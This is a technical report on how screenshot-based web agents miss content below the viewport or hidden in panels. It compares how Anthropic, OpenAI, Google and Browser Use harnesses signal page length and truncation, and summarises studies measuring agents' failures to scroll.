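# How vision-language agents misread partly visible web pages, and how to measure it

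## What does an agent receive when it reads a web page?

A web agent is an AI model that operates a browser to carry out a user's request, such as finding the cheapest charger in a shop or checking the terms of a refund. Many agents observe pages through screenshots, which normally show only what fits in the browser window. An agent that mistakes this part for the whole page can read every visible word correctly and still answer wrongly if the relevant text is further down.

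The model receives an observation of the page rather than the page itself. The software around the model, which developers call the harness, captures these observations, supplies the prompt and carries out the model's actions in the browser.

### The agent loop

The model and the application take turns. In Google's documentation for computer use with Gemini models, the application first sends the user's request with a screenshot of the current screen. The model returns an action, such as a click, scroll or keystroke. The application executes the action in the browser and sends back a new screenshot. This cycle of action and screenshot repeats until the model finishes or the application stops it. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* calls it the "agent loop".

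He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, put the same loop into symbols. At step *t* the model M gets a context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ, I),

where the o's are observations, the a's are the model's own earlier actions and I is the user's instruction. The model picks the next action, aₜ = M(cₜ), and the environment E answers with the next observation, oₜ₊₁ = E(oₜ, aₜ). The page itself appears nowhere in cₜ. If an observation leaves out a sentence, the model can get it from the page only through a later observation, and usually only if it first chooses an action that brings the sentence into view.

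Current harnesses slightly loosen the strict alternation between actions and screenshots. Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools let a model request several actions in one turn, and the OpenAI integration guide tells developers to return a screenshot after the whole batch. An agent that scrolls twice in one batch may therefore never receive a screenshot of what was visible between the two scrolls.

### One page, several observations

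For example, a shop's returns page might be 5,400 pixels tall. The browser's viewport, the part of the page visible at one moment, is 900 pixels high, so it shows one sixth of the page. The general returns policy is at the top, and an exception for sale items is 2,700 pixels down, at the start of the fourth screen. When a customer asks an agent which items can be returned, the agent reads only the top and answers that every item can be.

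These numbers are ordinary. Google's sample code sets a viewport of 1440 × 900 pixels. Information and product pages in *LongWebBench* (2026) are most often six to ten screens long, but the benchmark was built around long pages, so it is weak evidence about the average page. *A Large Visual, Qualitative and Quantitative Dataset of Web Pages* (2021) covers more general collections and reports mean heights of 3,859 and 3,560 pixels in its two sets, or about four 900-pixel viewports. Its tallest pages are near 50,000 pixels.

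What the agent receives from the returns page depends on the form of observation. The simplest form is a screenshot of the viewport, which is the default in Playwright, a widely used library for controlling browsers from code. Developers can also turn on an option that captures the full page, which Playwright's *Screenshots* guide compares to a photograph of a very tall screen. The default captures pixels 0 to 900 of the returns page and the full-page option captures all 5,400, but the full-page image is larger and harder to read.

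A vision agent is one that works mainly or only from such pictures. A text pipeline gives the model the page as text instead, which can mean at least three different things:

- **Extracted text** is the prose of the page without its layout. One of the sample programs in the OpenAI computer-use guide reads the text of the whole page body in a single call, and that call pays no attention to where the window ends. On the returns page it would deliver the sale exception along with everything else.
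- **HTML** is the markup from which the browser builds the page. It carries structure as well as words, and it can include material that a person looking at the screen would not find there.
- **The accessibility tree** is the browser's structured list of page elements with their roles and labels, made for screen readers. A product in a shop becomes a few lines: a link with the product's name, a piece of static text with the price, a button labelled "Add to cart".

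Text, like a screenshot, may give an agent only part of a page. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* has a function that returns the accessibility tree, but by default it lists only visible elements; the model must ask for "all" to get those outside the viewport. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note in *Whose Agent Are You?* that a vision agent may have to scroll before it can choose a button below the viewport, while a text-based agent may consider the same button earlier if its text version of the page includes off-screen elements.

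Many systems combine different forms of input. The agents in *ANGLER* (2026), a security benchmark, receive the accessibility tree, a screenshot of the current viewport, the page's address and their own previous action. The tree and the screenshot may not cover the same part of the page, since the tree can extend well below the bottom of the screenshot.

The choice between text and screenshots also affects what information the agent receives apart from scrolling. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) runs the same tasks on the same simulated websites under two harnesses. The text harness gives the model the instruction, its last action, any error message, the page's address and a filtered accessibility tree. The screenshot harness gives it only the instruction and the picture, and keeps the rest in a log that the model never receives.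 In one task, the agent must find the cheapest item in a category, and the page's address contains "sort=price-asc". The address gives the text agent a second piece of evidence that the cheapest product comes first, while the vision agent has to find the sort menu in the image.

Even the screenshots differ between models in that experiment, because the harness uses the size each developer recommends: 1280 × 720 pixels for Gemini and Qwen models, 1024 × 768 for Claude, and 1600 × 900 for OpenAI's models. At a height of 720 pixels, the returns page would fill seven and a half screens instead of six. The difference could be larger on a real site, since a narrower window often wraps text into more lines and makes the page longer.

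### How content goes missing from a screenshot

Off-screen content is page content that lies outside the viewport, or inside a region that someone must first scroll or open. The sale exception is the simplest case, because it lies below the bottom edge of the viewport and scrolling the page reveals it.

Agents can often find the elements they need without scrolling. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) divided full-page images of recorded web pages, which could reach 1,280 × 10,000 pixels, into blocks 1,000 pixels high. About 80% of the elements that the tasks required were in the first block. But those were elements to act on, and designers have good reason to put buttons and search boxes near the top. They have no similar reason to put an exception to a returns policy there.

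Other content sits in a region that scrolls separately from the page, such as a list inside a panel or a carousel of products. Scrolling the page does not scroll these regions, so the agent has to recognise that a region scrolls and direct its action there. In WebVoyager, for instance, it must name an element inside the region. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 667 phone app screens for *Chart the Invisible*, each with at least one scrollable region, and found more than one on 303 of them. That share does not carry over to the web, because the screens came from phone apps and were chosen because they scroll, but it does show that the instruction "scroll down" can be ambiguous.

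Sometimes scrolling does not reveal the information an agent needs. OpenAI's guide includes a sample parcel-pickup page that fits in a 1024 × 768 pixel window, but the locker number and pickup code appear only after a click on "Show pickup details". Tabs and collapsed questions on a help page also hide text until they are clicked. Kang and colleagues built a test page on which a button appears only while the pointer rests on a panel. Overlays, such as pop-ups and floating advertisements, can also cover text that lies within the viewport. Both kinds appeared on the live websites where He and colleagues tested their agent.

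Finally, the content may not have arrived yet. Many pages fetch some content after the browser first draws them, or only when the visitor scrolls near it. After an action, Google's sample code waits up to five seconds for the page to load, then one more second before taking the screenshot. On another of Kang and colleagues' test pages, a confirmation appears between 1.5 and 3 seconds after a click, so an early screenshot can miss it. Content the browser has not received is also missing from the HTML and the accessibility tree, so a text pipeline has no advantage here.

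The sale exception could be missing for any of these reasons. The agent's wrong answer would look the same each time, but the fix would be to scroll, click, or wait a few seconds, depending on the reason.

### False absence and false total

P is the content of the whole page, and V is the part the agent has received so far. Two kinds of wrong answer arise when V is smaller than P.

A **false absence** is a claim that the page lacks something that is in P but not in V. An example from the returns page is "There is no exception for sale items."

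A **false total** is a count, ranking or general rule that the agent draws from V and states about P, but that does not hold for P. An example from the returns page is "Every item can be returned."

One unseen sentence causes both errors here, and the second claim implies the first. They are still worth distinguishing because they take different work to check. Finding a single passage is enough to refute a false claim that something is absent, but checking a count or a claim about the cheapest product means going through everything the claim covers. Claims that something is present are much safer. If the agent reports that the page contains a returns policy, nothing further down can make that untrue.

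Neither error comes from misreading the visible text. If the visible part of the page gives customers 30 days to return an item and the agent reports 80, the agent has misread it, and a better view of the same pixels would fix the error. To separate the cases, imagine that the page really ended at the bottom edge of the viewport, and ask whether the answer would then be right. "80 days" would still be wrong, but "Every item can be returned" would be a fair summary of that shorter page. In a third case, which belongs to neither group, the agent scrolls down, receives the sentence about sale items and ignores it. The exception is then part of V, and the fault lies in how the agent used what it had.

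### From WebVoyager to current products

PIX2ACT, a 2023 system, chose its actions from screenshots alone. WebVoyager (He et al.) later used screenshots on live websites, with 643 tasks on 15 popular sites, including Amazon, Booking and Coursera. It used screenshots because HTML and accessibility trees can become so wordy that they interfere with the model's decisions. The browser window measured 1024 × 768 pixels. On every screenshot, a script drew numbered boxes around the links, buttons and fields so that the model could answer with an action like "click 12". The harness also gave the model the text, type and label of those elements, so the observation was mixed, with the screenshot as its main part.

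To shorten the input, the harness kept only the three most recent observations, along with the full record of the model's thoughts and actions. On the returns page, if each scroll moved the page by one screen, the agent would reach the sale exception on its fourth observation, just as the picture of the general policy dropped out of its input. It would then have to rely on whatever it had written down about that policy.

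WebVoyager completed 59.1% of the tasks, against 40.1% for a version that received only the accessibility tree. The text version did worst on sites such as Booking, which have calendars and other complex controls. Both figures come from GPT-4 models that are long out of date, but the error analysis is still more useful. When asked for the cheapest product, the agent sometimes named a cheap one on the screen without first sorting the list, which is how a false total arises. When asked how many quizzes an online course had, it replied that module 1 had three. The WebVoyager paper classes both errors as hallucinations, but under the definitions above the second is only an incomplete answer, because the reply names the module it covers. Hallucinations made up 21.8% of the failures examined, but that category includes other mistakes, such as typing into the wrong box, so the figure is not a rate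 for errors from partial views.

Screenshots remain a standard way to test agents. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that spans desktop, mobile and web, supports accessibility trees but uses only screenshots for its main results. The stated reason is that screenshots are available everywhere, while clean structural data is not. Products now offer a choice of inputs. Google's sample harness returns a screenshot and the page's address after each action. OpenAI has one toolset that uses screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and another that reads page text and works with controls and tabs. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends a third option, in which the model writes code to operate the browser. What the model receives then depends partly on what the code requests.

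Anthropic likewise separates a desktop tool, which works through screenshots, from a browser tool that combines screenshots with page structure. It advises reading the accessibility tree first, since the tree of a typical page often takes less processing than a picture, and taking a screenshot when layout or images matter. "Vision agent" therefore describes a setup more than a model. With the browser tool, the same Claude model on the same returns page receives the top 900 pixels if it takes a screenshot, or the elements in that area if it reads the tree with default settings. It receives the sale exception only if it scrolls, extracts the page's text or reads the tree with the "all" setting.

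## What tells an agent that a page continues?

The first 900 pixels of the returns page could also be a complete short page. To tell the difference, an agent needs a completeness signal, which is anything in the observation or the prompt that indicates whether it has the whole page. The page contains some of these signals, the browser can supply others on request, and the harness can add its own.

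### Who supplies which signal

The page's own signals are the ones a person would use:

- A scrollbar. The browser draws it, but the page's styles can change or hide it. The length of the handle shows roughly what share of the page is in view, which is a sixth of the track on the returns page.
- Content cut by the edge of the window, such as half a line of text or the top of a product photo.
- Counts and page controls, such as "showing 1–20 of 340", a row of page numbers or a "Load more" button.
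- References to other parts of the page, such as a table of contents or the words "see exceptions below".
- A footer with legal notices and contact links. This one points the other way and suggests that the page is over.

The scrollbar and the cut line appear only in the picture, but a text pipeline can also receive the counts, references and footer. Counts protect best against false totals because they show how much is missing in the same units the question uses. An agent that has read "1–20 of 340" has good reason not to call the cheapest of 20 chargers the cheapest in the shop.

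Whether these cues help depends on the site's design and on whether models notice them. If the general returns policy ends above the bottom of the window and the scrollbar is hidden, the screenshot may contain no sign that a sale exception exists further down.

The browser has exact measurements. If H is the height of the page, h the height of the viewport and y the distance already scrolled, then the part still below the viewport is

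H − h − y.

At the top of the returns page, this comes to 5,400 − 900 − 0 = 4,500 pixels. Software that controls a browser can retrieve these numbers. A test in Firefox's source code, available on Searchfox, gets the content size and viewport position with a single command. But a screenshot doesn't include these numbers, so the model receives them only if the harness passes them on or gives the model a way to retrieve them.

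The harness can pass on the browser's measurements, mark the start and end of the page, and report whether an action worked. When it shortens the text, it can also report this to the model in a line called a truncation notice. Shortening the text without this notice is called silent truncation. Only the harness can supply the notice, because neither the page nor the browser records what the harness dropped.

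Unless the harness always adds a notice when it cuts an observation, the model cannot tell from a missing notice whether the observation is complete.

### Text and pictures in Anthropic's browser tool

Anthropic's browser tool for Claude defines 31 actions, such as `read_page`, `screenshot` and `scroll`, and the developer of each application supplies the code that carries them out. The documentation describes what that code should return for each action, with very different guidance for text and pictures.

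For `read_page`, which returns the accessibility tree, the code should cap the output at 50,000 characters and include a notice of the cap in the text. Claude can then ask for less at a time, either by requesting fewer levels of the tree or by reading only the contents of one named element.

Text can also be missing for reasons other than length. By default, `read_page` leaves out off-screen elements, and it stops 15 levels down the tree. The `find` action returns up to 20 elements that match a description, so a search for "add to cart" buttons on a page with 340 chargers could return only 20 of them. The documentation doesn't require a notice in any of these cases. A default read of the returns page would probably come to a few thousand characters, far below the cap, so the model would get neither the sale exception nor a notice that text was missing.

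Anthropic tells Claude about the tool's limits in advance, so the model has a general reason to suspect that elements are missing. But the tool's result may not show whether any are missing from a given page.

For `screenshot`, the code only has to capture the viewport and return an image. Developers may add a line of text, such as the documentation's example, "Screenshot captured." They can also attach a record of the open tabs, with the title and address of each, but this record has no field for scroll position or page height. If a screenshot comes back without any text, Claude usually doesn't receive the tab record until a later result that includes text. Claude could measure the page by running JavaScript, but that action is off by default for security reasons.

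Anthropic gives no reason for the difference. A likely reason is that capped text is only part of what the model requested, while a viewport screenshot is all of it. The sale exception is missing from both, but only the capped text has to come with a warning.

The API, the service that passes messages between the application and Claude, does not enforce these conventions. If a developer's code cuts the text at 50,000 characters and leaves out the notice, the API still accepts the request. A convention that developers sometimes skip may be worse than none, because when cut text usually carries a notice, the model has some reason to treat text without one as complete.

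The developer may not have written this code either. Browser Use, an open-source browser agent, offers a ready-made implementation of all 31 actions, and if the developer uses it, Claude receives Browser Use's wording.

### Tools that return only a picture

Anthropic's computer tool, which works on whole desktops, returns no page text and so has no truncation notice. Anthropic considers a short text such as "OK" a sufficient result after Claude scrolls. Claude typically ends a group of actions with a screenshot, and the application can attach one if it does not. These screenshots cover the full display, so they can include the browser's frame, which the browser tool's screenshots leave out. Anthropic advises developers to return screenshots with "relevant metadata such as timestamp or display state". This could include the scroll position, although Anthropic does not mention it.

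OpenAI's equivalent is just as sparse. In OpenAI's example, the result of a batch of actions contains the screenshot and a setting for its level of detail, but no text about the page. The status "completed" on the model's request means only that the model has finished writing the request, and the application still has to do the scrolling.

OpenAI's other two routes allow more signals that a page continues. In the sample code for its browser toolset, the page-reading function returns the page's text and a list called "omitted". The name suggests that the list records what the code left out, but the guide does not explain it, and the list is empty in the sample, where the page is a small form.

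The third route lets the model write code. In the JavaScript version, this code can use Playwright to get the height of the page, which the model can compare with the height of the viewport. The tool description gives the viewport size as 1440 × 900. The Python version works through the mouse, the keyboard and screenshots of the desktop, and gives no such direct access to the page.

In Google's *Computer use*, each action returns only the usual screenshot and address, plus an error message if the action raised one. The scroll action takes a distance in pixels, 300 by default. At that setting, an agent would have to scroll the returns page seven times to see the sale exception and 15 times to reach the bottom. Apart from the page's own cues, the results would not show how far the agent had scrolled or how much was left.

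### Reporting the distance above and below

Some harnesses give the model the browser's measurements as text. Versions of Browser Use before 1.0 could send a text description of the browser along with the screenshot. The description listed the interactive elements inside the viewport, with one line before the list and another after it. If the page continued below the viewport, the line after the list gave the remaining distance in pixels and in screens, followed by the advice to "scroll to see more or extract structured data". Otherwise, the line was "[End of page]". The line before the list did the same for the part of the page above the viewport, or was "[Start of page]" if there was nothing above.

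A separate line summarised the scroll position. At the top of the returns page, it would have included "0.0 pages above, 5.0 pages below, 6.0 total pages", where a "page" is one viewport height. It also gave the position as a percentage, y / (H − h). With the sale exception at the top of the window, y is 2,700, so the model would have read that it was 60% of the way down, with 1,800 pixels left to scroll.

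A written measurement showing that the page continues removes the main ambiguity of the screenshot, because the model no longer has to infer this from a cut line or a thin grey bar. It may not change the model's answer, but it adds only a few dozen words alongside the image.

The same code cut the list of elements at 40,000 characters by default, but it put the notice "(truncated to 40000 characters)" in the heading above the list rather than at the cut. It then added the closing line after the shortened list. When the window was at the bottom of a very dense page, the model could therefore receive an incomplete list ending in "[End of page]", which was correct about the scroll position but wrongly suggested that the list was complete.

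The code also treated a missing measurement as zero, so if the browser failed to supply the number of pixels below, the text would still end with "[End of page]". A safer design would have a third message for when this number is missing.

Browser Use has since moved away from this approach. Zunic (2026), in *browser-use 1.0.8*, describes an agent that operates the browser by writing Python, with direct access to the browser's control protocol. Version 1.0 came out on November 10, 2026. The model can get the page's height at any time and search the whole text without scrolling. Nous Research, whose Hermes agent also runs Python that the model writes, lists the helper `page_info()` among the functions that text-only models should use first.

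The old design sent the distance with every observation, whereas a model that writes its own code gets it only if the code requests it. This matters for the errors in this report because an agent will request the distance if it has already inferred that the page continues, but has no reason to if it mistakes the top of the returns page for the whole page.

### When the signals mislead

Scrollbars are the least dependable visual signal. Many phones and computers draw them only while the page is moving, and automated browsers that run without a visible window often hide them altogether. A screenshot taken when the page is still may therefore have no scrollbar, even if the page is long.

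The browser's measurements are exact, but they describe only what has loaded so far, which is a problem on pages that load more items as the visitor scrolls. Suppose the shop loads its 340 chargers 20 at a time, and each batch takes up 3,000 pixels. The full list would be 51,000 pixels tall, but at first the browser measures 3,000, and a harness like the old Browser Use would report 2.3 screens below. The agent scrolls down by 2,100 pixels. If the harness measures again before the next batch arrives, the result is zero and the model reads "[End of page]" when 320 chargers have yet to load. The line "showing 1–20 of 340" would be a much better guide, if the site has one.

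Page height also doesn't account for text that takes up no space yet. On OpenAI's parcel-pickup page, "[End of page]" would be correct even while the pickup code was still hidden. Regions that scroll separately cause a similar problem. If a shop puts its product list in a panel that fills the window, the page itself has nothing below the viewport, however long the list is. An agent would need to measure the panel separately.

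Even the full accessibility tree can omit part of a page, because some sites build only the rows of a long list that are near the viewport and replace them as the visitor scrolls. According to Anthropic, the tree often fails to describe such lists, and Claude then has to work from screenshots.

### Scrolls that fail without an error

Even when an agent detects that a page continues, its attempt to scroll may fail while the harness reports success. Most harnesses report an error only when their own code fails, so if the browser accepts the scroll command but the page doesn't move, the result is still "OK". Anthropic warns that scrolling has no effect in some applications, where keys such as Page Down can help, and that Claude sometimes treats an action as successful without checking. It suggests prompting the model to take a screenshot after each step and evaluate the outcome.

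The sample code in Google's guide has this failure. The guide lists scrolling among the actions the model may request, but the Python and JavaScript samples do not implement it. If the model requests a scroll, the program prints a warning on the developer's screen and sends the model the page's address and a new screenshot, with no error. The samples do not handle key presses either, so Page Down would fail in the same way. A developer building a real product would presumably notice and add the missing actions, but anyone who tests a model with the unmodified samples would be testing an agent that cannot scroll. OpenAI's parcel-pickup sample does not support scrolling either, but it explicitly rejects requests to scroll.

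In a post on Google's developer forum, *Browser subagent scroll commands silently fail on pages with dynamic content*, a user describes asking a browser agent to scroll a page with a long list. The page either did not move or moved briefly and snapped back to the top, yet the agent reported that it had scrolled. The browser's recorded scroll position sometimes changed while the visible page stayed at the top. Scrolling by hand worked on the same page in the same browser. This is one user's account, with no failure rate, but it shows that a harness could give the model a scroll distance that is correctly calculated from the browser's numbers but does not match the picture. On the returns page, the model might read that it had scrolled down 1,500 pixels while looking at the top of the page again.

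A failed scroll does the most damage when the prompt leads the model to mistake it for the end of the page. In CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.toolkits.browser_toolkit*, part of an open-source project for building agents, the instructions tell the model that if the page does not change after it scrolls down, it has reached the bottom. This rule is usually sensible, but a failed scroll also leaves the page unchanged. A model still at the top of the returns page would then conclude that it had read to the end, and would take the failed scroll as evidence for "There is no exception for sale items."

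The harness can separate these cases by comparing the scroll position before and after the action:

- If y has increased, the browser has registered a movement.
- If y is unchanged and equal to H − h, the page was already at the bottom.
- If y is unchanged and less than H − h, the scroll failed or moved some other region.

The harness would also have to compare the two screenshots to catch the failure in the forum post, where the position changed but the picture did not. Cua's *Drive a browser*, the guide to another browser-control tool, explains that when the tool simulates a click by sending events directly to the page, it returns the effect as "unverifiable". The guide tells developers to verify the result with a fresh snapshot. The same label would suit a scroll that the harness has sent but not checked.

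The table compares what each interface's documentation or sample code specifies. Developers can add their own signals to most of these interfaces.

| Interface | Notice when text is cut | Scroll position or page height | What the model gets after a scroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic browser tool, `read_page` | Yes, at 50,000 characters; none specified for off-screen elements or the depth limit | Not required | A short acknowledgment; the model must read the page again |
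| Anthropic browser tool, `screenshot` | Does not apply | Not required; developers may add text | A short acknowledgment, with an optional image |
| Anthropic computer tool | Does not apply | Not required | "OK" is enough |
| OpenAI computer tool | Does not apply | None | A screenshot |
| OpenAI browser toolset (sample) | An "omitted" list, empty and unexplained | None | The sample has no scroll action |
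| Google computer use | Does not apply | None | The address and a screenshot, plus an error if the code raised one |
| Browser Use before 1.0 | Yes, at 40,000 characters by default | Yes, with every description of the browser | New distances above and below |
| Zunic's Browser Use 1.0 | Depends on the model's code | Available if the model asks | Depends on the model's code |

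## Do vision agents notice that there is more to see?

A sign that the page continues helps only if the agent acts on it. *Chart the Invisible* (Hu and colleagues, October 2026), the study that supplied the app screens mentioned earlier, tested this directly on phone apps. When the element a vision agent needed was off the screen, the agent made the right swipe in only 42.9% of cases.

The study covers Android apps, not web pages. Its percentages don't transfer to a browser, because phone screens are small and apps often put content in carousels that scroll sideways. But agents in both settings have to decide whether to act on what the screenshot shows or look further first.

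### Swipes and clicks in 55 apps

Hu and colleagues gave each agent one screenshot and a description of an element, and asked for the next action. In 26 cases, the element was in plain view and the correct action was to click it. In the other 192, at least a quarter of the element was off the screen and the correct action was to swipe. A swipe of any length counted as correct if it was in the right place and the right direction.

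The seven agents were two general-purpose models, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-VL, and five models specialised in operating interfaces. On average they succeeded in 90.1% of the click cases and 42.9% of the swipe cases. Three of the specialised models got all 26 clicks right but made the right swipe only 35% to 42% of the time. GPT-5.4 did best on swipes, at about 49%.

In 83.7% of the failed swipe cases, the agent clicked a wrong element that was visible. Combined with the success rate, this means that roughly 43% of all swipe cases ended in a correct swipe, 48% in a wrong click, and 9% in some other error, such as a swipe in the wrong direction. Agents that decided to swipe therefore usually did it correctly, and most failures came from deciding to click instead. On the returns page, an equivalent error would be clicking a "Sale" link in the top menu when looking for the rules on sale items.

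The test measured the agents' next actions, not their answers, so no agent in it claimed that something was absent. An agent can also recover more easily from a wrong click than from a wrong answer, since it can go back.

The test was easier than the returns page in another way. It described a particular element, so if that element wasn't in the screenshot, the agent could infer that it was somewhere else. A customer who asks which items can be returned gives no such hint. The visible policy looks complete, and nothing in the question suggests that an exception is missing. Agents may well do worse on such questions, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

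### Half-visible targets

Content cut off by the edge of the screen is one of the signals that a page continues, and app designers often leave half a card showing for this reason. One would expect it to help. But agents succeeded in 36.8% of the cases where the target was partly visible, against 47.2% where it was invisible. (Hu and colleagues counted a target as partly visible if 25% to 75% of it was on the screen, and as invisible below that.)

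Averaging the seven agents' scores within each type of region shows where the difference comes from:

| What scrolls | Target partly visible | Target invisible |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the screen, vertically | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| A smaller region, vertically | 43.5% | 57.6% |
| Most or all of the screen, horizontally | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| A smaller region, horizontally | 23.1% | 37.1% |

In the top row, which is the closest to an ordinary web page, the cut edge made no difference. Most of the gap comes from smaller regions, such as a carousel or a list inside a panel. A cut edge is therefore not a reliable cue, but the study gives no reason to think it does harm on a page that scrolls as a whole.

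Hu and colleagues do not explain the gap. One possible reason is that the study accepted only a swipe, even though clicking the visible half of a button will often work. Some of the "failures" may have been sensible clicks on the right target. The experiment did not include cut-off lines of text, where clicking would not reveal the missing half.

Swipe direction affected success more than visibility did. Agents succeeded in 57.4% of the cases that needed a vertical swipe and 25.3% of those that needed a horizontal one, which fits the convention that lists run downwards. Web pages also have content that scrolls sideways, such as product carousels and wide comparison tables. An agent that misses the last two columns of a pricing table could easily miscount the plans on offer.

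### Teaching a model to find scrollable regions

Hu and colleagues suspected that agents fail to swipe partly because they can't tell which parts of a screen scroll. They built a detector, Hagasu, that takes a screenshot and returns a box around each scrollable region. They made it in four steps:

1. **Collecting screens.** The 667 screens came from 49 apps, which the researchers went through by hand. With each screen they also saved Android's own structural description of it, which labels some elements as scrollable.
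2. **Drawing the boxes.** Software turned those labels into candidate boxes, ignored any that covered 4% of the screen or less, and added candidates from the image itself. Two of the researchers then checked every screen independently, removing wrong boxes and adding missing ones, and a third settled disagreements.
3. **Training the visual part.** They started from Qwen3.5-9B, an existing vision-language model, and used LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. In this first stage they adapted only the part that processes images, so that it would learn what scrollable regions look like.
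4. **Training the language part.** In the second stage they froze the adapted visual part and trained additions to the language model, along with the component that passes visual features to it. The aim was to connect the look of a region with the fact that a swipe moves it.

The model tended to miss some regions on screens that had several, so the researchers repeated each training screen once for every region it contained, up to five times. This turned 540 screens into 964 training examples.

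On 67 test screens, Hagasu found 78.5% of the scrollable regions, compared with 29.2% for the same model without training. A box counted as a match if the area it shared with a human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two covered. One-stage training reached 60.0%, two-stage training reached 64.6%, and repeating the busier screens raised this to 78.5%. Repeating them also produced more false boxes, and almost a third of the final version's boxes matched no real region. Hagasu got the complete set of regions right on 43.3% of the screens.

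When Hu and colleagues gave the untrained model the candidates from Android's description, it found 52.1% of the regions. Android evidently has information about scrolling that the model doesn't get from the picture, although Android's labels are incomplete too.

The 29.2% is good evidence that an ordinary vision model is poor at outlining what scrolls. It is weaker evidence that the model can't detect scrolling at all, because a model could detect it and still outline the area inaccurately. Hagasu's score may also overstate its ability, because the researchers split their data by screenshot rather than by app. With about 14 screens per app, most test screens probably came from apps that were also in the training data.

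### Marking the regions on the screenshot

To help an agent, Hagasu draws numbered boxes on each screenshot to mark predicted scrollable regions, and the harness adds a sentence to the prompt explaining what the boxes mean. The agent still chooses every action.

Hu and colleagues first tried this offline. They recorded people completing 60 tasks, which came to 99 swipes and 146 clicks, and asked nine models for the next action at each step. Here they scored only the type of action, so any swipe counted as correct where the person had swiped. Each model saw the plain screenshots, the same screenshots with Hagasu's boxes, and a version with boxes that people had drawn. The averages were:

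| | Plain screenshot | Hagasu's boxes | Human-made boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model swiped where the person swiped | 46.0% | 53.9% | 52.6% |
| Model clicked where the person clicked | 95.2% | 93.5% | 92.4% |
| Model swiped where the person clicked | 2.1% | 3.9% | 4.3% |

With Hagasu's boxes, all nine models swiped more often, by 2 to 18 percentage points. Qwen3.5-9B, the model from which Hagasu was made, gained the most, rising from 24.2% to 42.4%. It also had the largest rise in needless swipes, from none to 7.5% of the click steps. For the two models that swiped most reliably to begin with, GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, the gain was 7 points, and needless swipes rose by about 1 point.

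The researchers then ran three of the models on a real phone, with 18 tasks that each needed at least one swipe. Each model attempted every task three times with the boxes and three times without. The boxes raised the overall completion rate from 64.8% to 82.7%. GPT-6-Luna's rate rose from 50.0% to 70.4%, and both Qwen models completed 88.9% of their attempts with the boxes.

This gain is larger than the offline one, probably because a live agent gets several chances to swipe, and one good swipe can turn a failure into a success. The comparison is rough, though, because the live test used only the three models that had done best with the boxes.

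The boxes lengthened each run from roughly 91 seconds to 140. Hagasu limited the delay by reusing stored results for well over half of the screens. The number of actions per task changed little, falling by about one for both Qwen models and rising by one or two for GPT-6-Luna. All 18 tasks required a swipe, so the live test doesn't show how often the boxes would make an agent explore unnecessarily in everyday use. The only evidence on that comes from the offline figures.

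The boxes can also mislead the agent. In one live run, Qwen3.8-27B had to find a Korean rail pass in TrainPal, a ticket app. The home page has a carousel of passes that doesn't include it, and the full catalogue is behind a "View more" button further down. Hagasu marked the carousel but not the page around it. The agent swiped to the end of the carousel, kept swiping after it stopped moving, and ended the task without finding the pass. In a successful run without the boxes, the same model scrolled the page, found the button and reached the pass through the catalogue. An incomplete set of boxes can therefore act like a false "[End of page]", because the agent treats the marked region as the only place left to look.

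### Perfect boxes did no better

The human-made boxes are the most informative part of the study. They didn't help models more than Hagasu's boxes did, even though Hagasu misses about a fifth of the regions and draws some that don't exist. Models swiped in 52.6% of the swipe steps with human-made boxes and 53.9% with Hagasu's. That difference, about one step in 99, is too small to mean much.

Poor perception of scrollable regions causes some of the swipes that agents miss, but on this evidence only a fairly small share. Models missed 54.0% of the swipes without boxes marking these regions and 47.4% with human-made boxes, so showing them exactly where to swipe removed about an eighth of the misses.

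Some of the remaining misses may not be mistakes, because the benchmark compares each model with one recorded route and there is often another way to complete the task. A model that taps a search box instead of swiping, as the person in the recording did, may finish the task sooner and still get no credit.

The boxes also show only where a swipe is possible, not whether anything is left to find, so a carousel at its last card gets the same box as one at its first. The old Browser Use line "5.0 pages below" would provide that missing information, but Hu and colleagues did not test anything like it. Their control therefore doesn't rule out that agents would look further if they knew how much they were missing.

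*SkillShift-Bench* (2026), which concerns agents on changing websites, describes a method that records whether the page can still scroll. If it can, the agent may treat a missing target as one it has yet to reach, but if little is left to scroll, the absence is stronger evidence that the target isn't on the page.

The study also did not include a version with the added sentence but no boxes, or one with boxes in the wrong places. Flawed boxes worked as well as accurate ones, so some of the benefit may have come from simply reminding the agent that it could scroll. A reminder would take much less compute than a second model and would be easy to test.

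### How agents scroll on websites

There is less evidence from real websites. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students used a specially built site. They wanted to help websites detect agents, but the recordings also show how the agents scroll. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum.

The agents scrolled in two ways. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to a particular position, sometimes the same one on repeated visits, which suggests that they had the page's structure and already knew where the element was. If so, they don't face quite the problem this report is about, because they don't rely on screenshots to learn what lies below. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved in short bursts, as expected of agents that scroll a little, take a screenshot and decide what to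 do next. Browser Use did both.

The students scrolled for longer and further than most of the agents. ChatGPT Agent was the exception and exceeded the students on both measures, so agents that work from screenshots do not always scroll less than people.

These figures describe individual bursts of scrolling, not the share of the page that each visitor saw. An agent that makes many small moves can cover as much of a page as a person who makes a few long ones. All seven agents completed all three tasks despite scrolling less than people do, but none of the tasks included an exception at the bottom of the page that an agent could have missed.

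*MolmoWeb* (Gupta, Wolters and colleagues, 2026) describes a more specific weakness in an open web agent of the same name. The agent works from screenshots and has one action for scrolling the page and another for scrolling at a chosen point, such as inside a panel. A version trained only on human demonstrations used both. After the researchers added software-generated demonstrations, which scrolled only the page and always by one full screen, the model almost always scrolled the page. Such an agent can notice that a product list continues and still fail to scroll it if the list is in its own panel.

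### Why agents stay with what is visible

Poor perception of scrolling, which Hu and colleagues tested directly, accounts for part of the problem. Other possible causes are a preference for any plausible option in view, training on images that always contain the answer, and pressure to take fewer steps. The evidence for these is less direct, and more than one may contribute.

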